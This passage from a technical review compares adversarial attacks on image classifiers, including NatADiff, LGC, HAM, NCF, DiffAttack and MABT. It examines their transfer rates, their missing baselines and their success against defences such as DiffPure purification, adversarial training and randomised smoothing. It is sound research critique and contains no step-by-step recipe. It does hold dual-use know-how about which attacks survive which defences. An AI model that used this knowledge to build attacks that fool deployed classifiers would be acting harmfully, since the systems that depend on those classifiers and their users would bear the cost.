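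However, the highest transfer rate in that study came from its worst images, which were visibly damaged. NatADiff made them by attacking ViT-H with random target classes. They fooled the eight other classifiers 70.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the cleaner images made with similar target classes. Collins and colleagues attribute part of that success to the damage, so a high transfer rate alone is weak evidence that images are close to the manifold.

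NatADiff's success rates also lack a suitable baseline. Classifiers mislabel 5.7% of the original photographs in the comparison, but NatADiff generates new images, which classifiers may mislabel more often even without an attack. Plain classifier guidance gives a rough idea of that error rate. Its adversarial changes are almost invisible, yet with random target classes its images fooled the eight other classifiers 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for PGD's faint perturbations of real photographs.

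One defence that Collins and colleagues tested averages the classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each image. It cut plain guidance's success against ResNet-50, the surrogate, from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to the 30.4% for the other classifiers. Most likely, the defence removed the perturbation, and about 30% of the generated images would have fooled these classifiers without any perturbation. NatADiff still succeeds much more often than that, but part of its lead over attacks on real photographs comes from starting with generated images.

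### How much room the manifold leaves

Staying on a manifold may also make it harder to find an adversarial image at all. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator with $k$ latent numbers can produce only a $k$-dimensional surface of images, which may contain no adversarial image close to the original photograph. The paper's attack, LGC, doesn't rely on transfer because it queries the target model repeatedly and uses only the labels returned, but the same limit would apply to attacks that do rely on transfer.

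LGC searches the latent space of an autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder $G$. It adds the difference between two decoded images to the original photograph:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z) - G(z_x)$$

where $z_x$ is the photograph's latent and $z$ is the one that the attack adjusts. Khine and colleagues call this difference a chord, since it connects two points on the generator's surface. They prove that the set of all chords has dimension at most $2k$, and say that this up to doubles the space available to the attack. A circle illustrates the idea. It is one-dimensional, but the chords between its points run in every direction of the plane.

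The doubling happens only if both ends of the chord can move freely. For a given photograph, $z_x$ is fixed and only $z$ can vary, so the attack searches a shifted copy of the original surface, which still has at most $k$ dimensions. LGC's advantage is instead that the shifted surface passes exactly through the photograph, so setting $z = z_x$ returns the photograph unchanged, whereas an ordinary latent attack starts from an imperfect reconstruction.

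LGC preserved images well in tests. After 5,000 queries in an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, its LPIPS was 0.017, compared with 0.217 for CGBA, the pixel attack whose search method it borrows. But that comparison doesn't show how much the attack gains by leaving the generator's surface. A fairer test would be to run the same search with $G(z)$ as the adversarial image.

On-manifold attacks may transfer better partly because they have to make larger changes. In the face classifiers that Peng and colleagues studied, a small step along the image manifold would have to be about six times as long as one along the full gradient to raise the loss equally, because so little of the gradient lay along the manifold. A test of whether closeness to the manifold itself improves transfer would need to compare on-manifold and off-manifold images that differ from their originals by the same amount.

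### Defences and purification

Wang and colleagues tested adversarial images made with ResNet-50 against eight defences. Four process the image before classification, for example by denoising it or by resizing and padding it at random. The other four are classifiers adversarially trained on perturbed images. HAM had the highest average success rate, 67.11%, followed by ACA at 62.09% and DiffAttack at 60.73%. The paper highlights a gain of 10.5%, which is relative to DiffAttack. The gain relative to ACA is 8%, or 5.0 percentage points.

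Adversarial training hardly affected HAM, whose images fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 in 69.5% of cases and an adversarially trained one in 68.0%. For DIM, the rate fell from 70.7% to 25.3%. HAM therefore doesn't depend on the kind of faint pixel pattern that adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore. But this doesn't show that its images are on the manifold, because adversarial training also hardly affected NCF, which only recolours photographs. NCF's rate was 33.4% against the ordinary model and 34.7% against the adversarially trained one.

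Diffusion-based purification seems a more relevant test because it is meant to return images to the manifold. Under DiffPure, the standard method of this kind, HAM succeeded 83.9% of the time and NCF 84.1%. NCF often produces unnatural colours, so surviving purification doesn't prove that an image was on the manifold. A purifier's output isn't guaranteed to be natural either. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often classifiers mislabel clean photographs after purification.

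Collins and colleagues tested DiffPure with more classifiers, also on images made with ResNet-50. The table shows the result for ResNet-50, the surrogate, separately from the average for the eight other classifiers.

| Attack | ResNet-50, before (%) | ResNet-50, after (%) | Others, before (%) | Others, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| NCF | 74.8 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 56.9 |
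| DiffAttack | 92.5 | 45.9 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 56.8 |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 59.2 |

PGD's row gives an estimate of the missing baseline. Its perturbations had almost no effect on the other classifiers, but after purification these classifiers mislabelled 22.4% of the images, so most of those errors must come from the purifier. NCF's success against the other classifiers nearly doubled after purification. Collins and colleagues suggest that unusual colours put the image in a region of low probability, from which the purifier can't recover the original. If so, NCF succeeds after purification because its images are off the manifold.

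DiffAttack did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it succeeded 78.0% of the time under DiffPure. Purification strength and the choice of classifier can both affect the success rate, so the papers' rates aren't comparable.

MABT's results under defences are also uneven. Combined with a momentum attack, it raised average success against five defences from 18.1% to 37.3%. Success rose by about the same proportion without defences, so anchoring doesn't seem to make perturbations especially hard to remove. Against a trained denoiser, success rose from 27.1% to 59.8%. Against randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote, it rose only from 9.4% to 14.8%. Smoothing protects against small perturbations in any direction, including those along the manifold.

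DiffAttack's row in the table best supports a link between transfer and survival. Purification halved its success against the surrogate but barely changed its success against the other classifiers. This is consistent with purification removing a perturbation specific to ResNet-50 and leaving changes that fool classifiers in general. But purification could also have removed attacks on the other classifiers while causing about as many new errors. Recording whether each image kept the same wrong label after purification would help distinguish these explanations.
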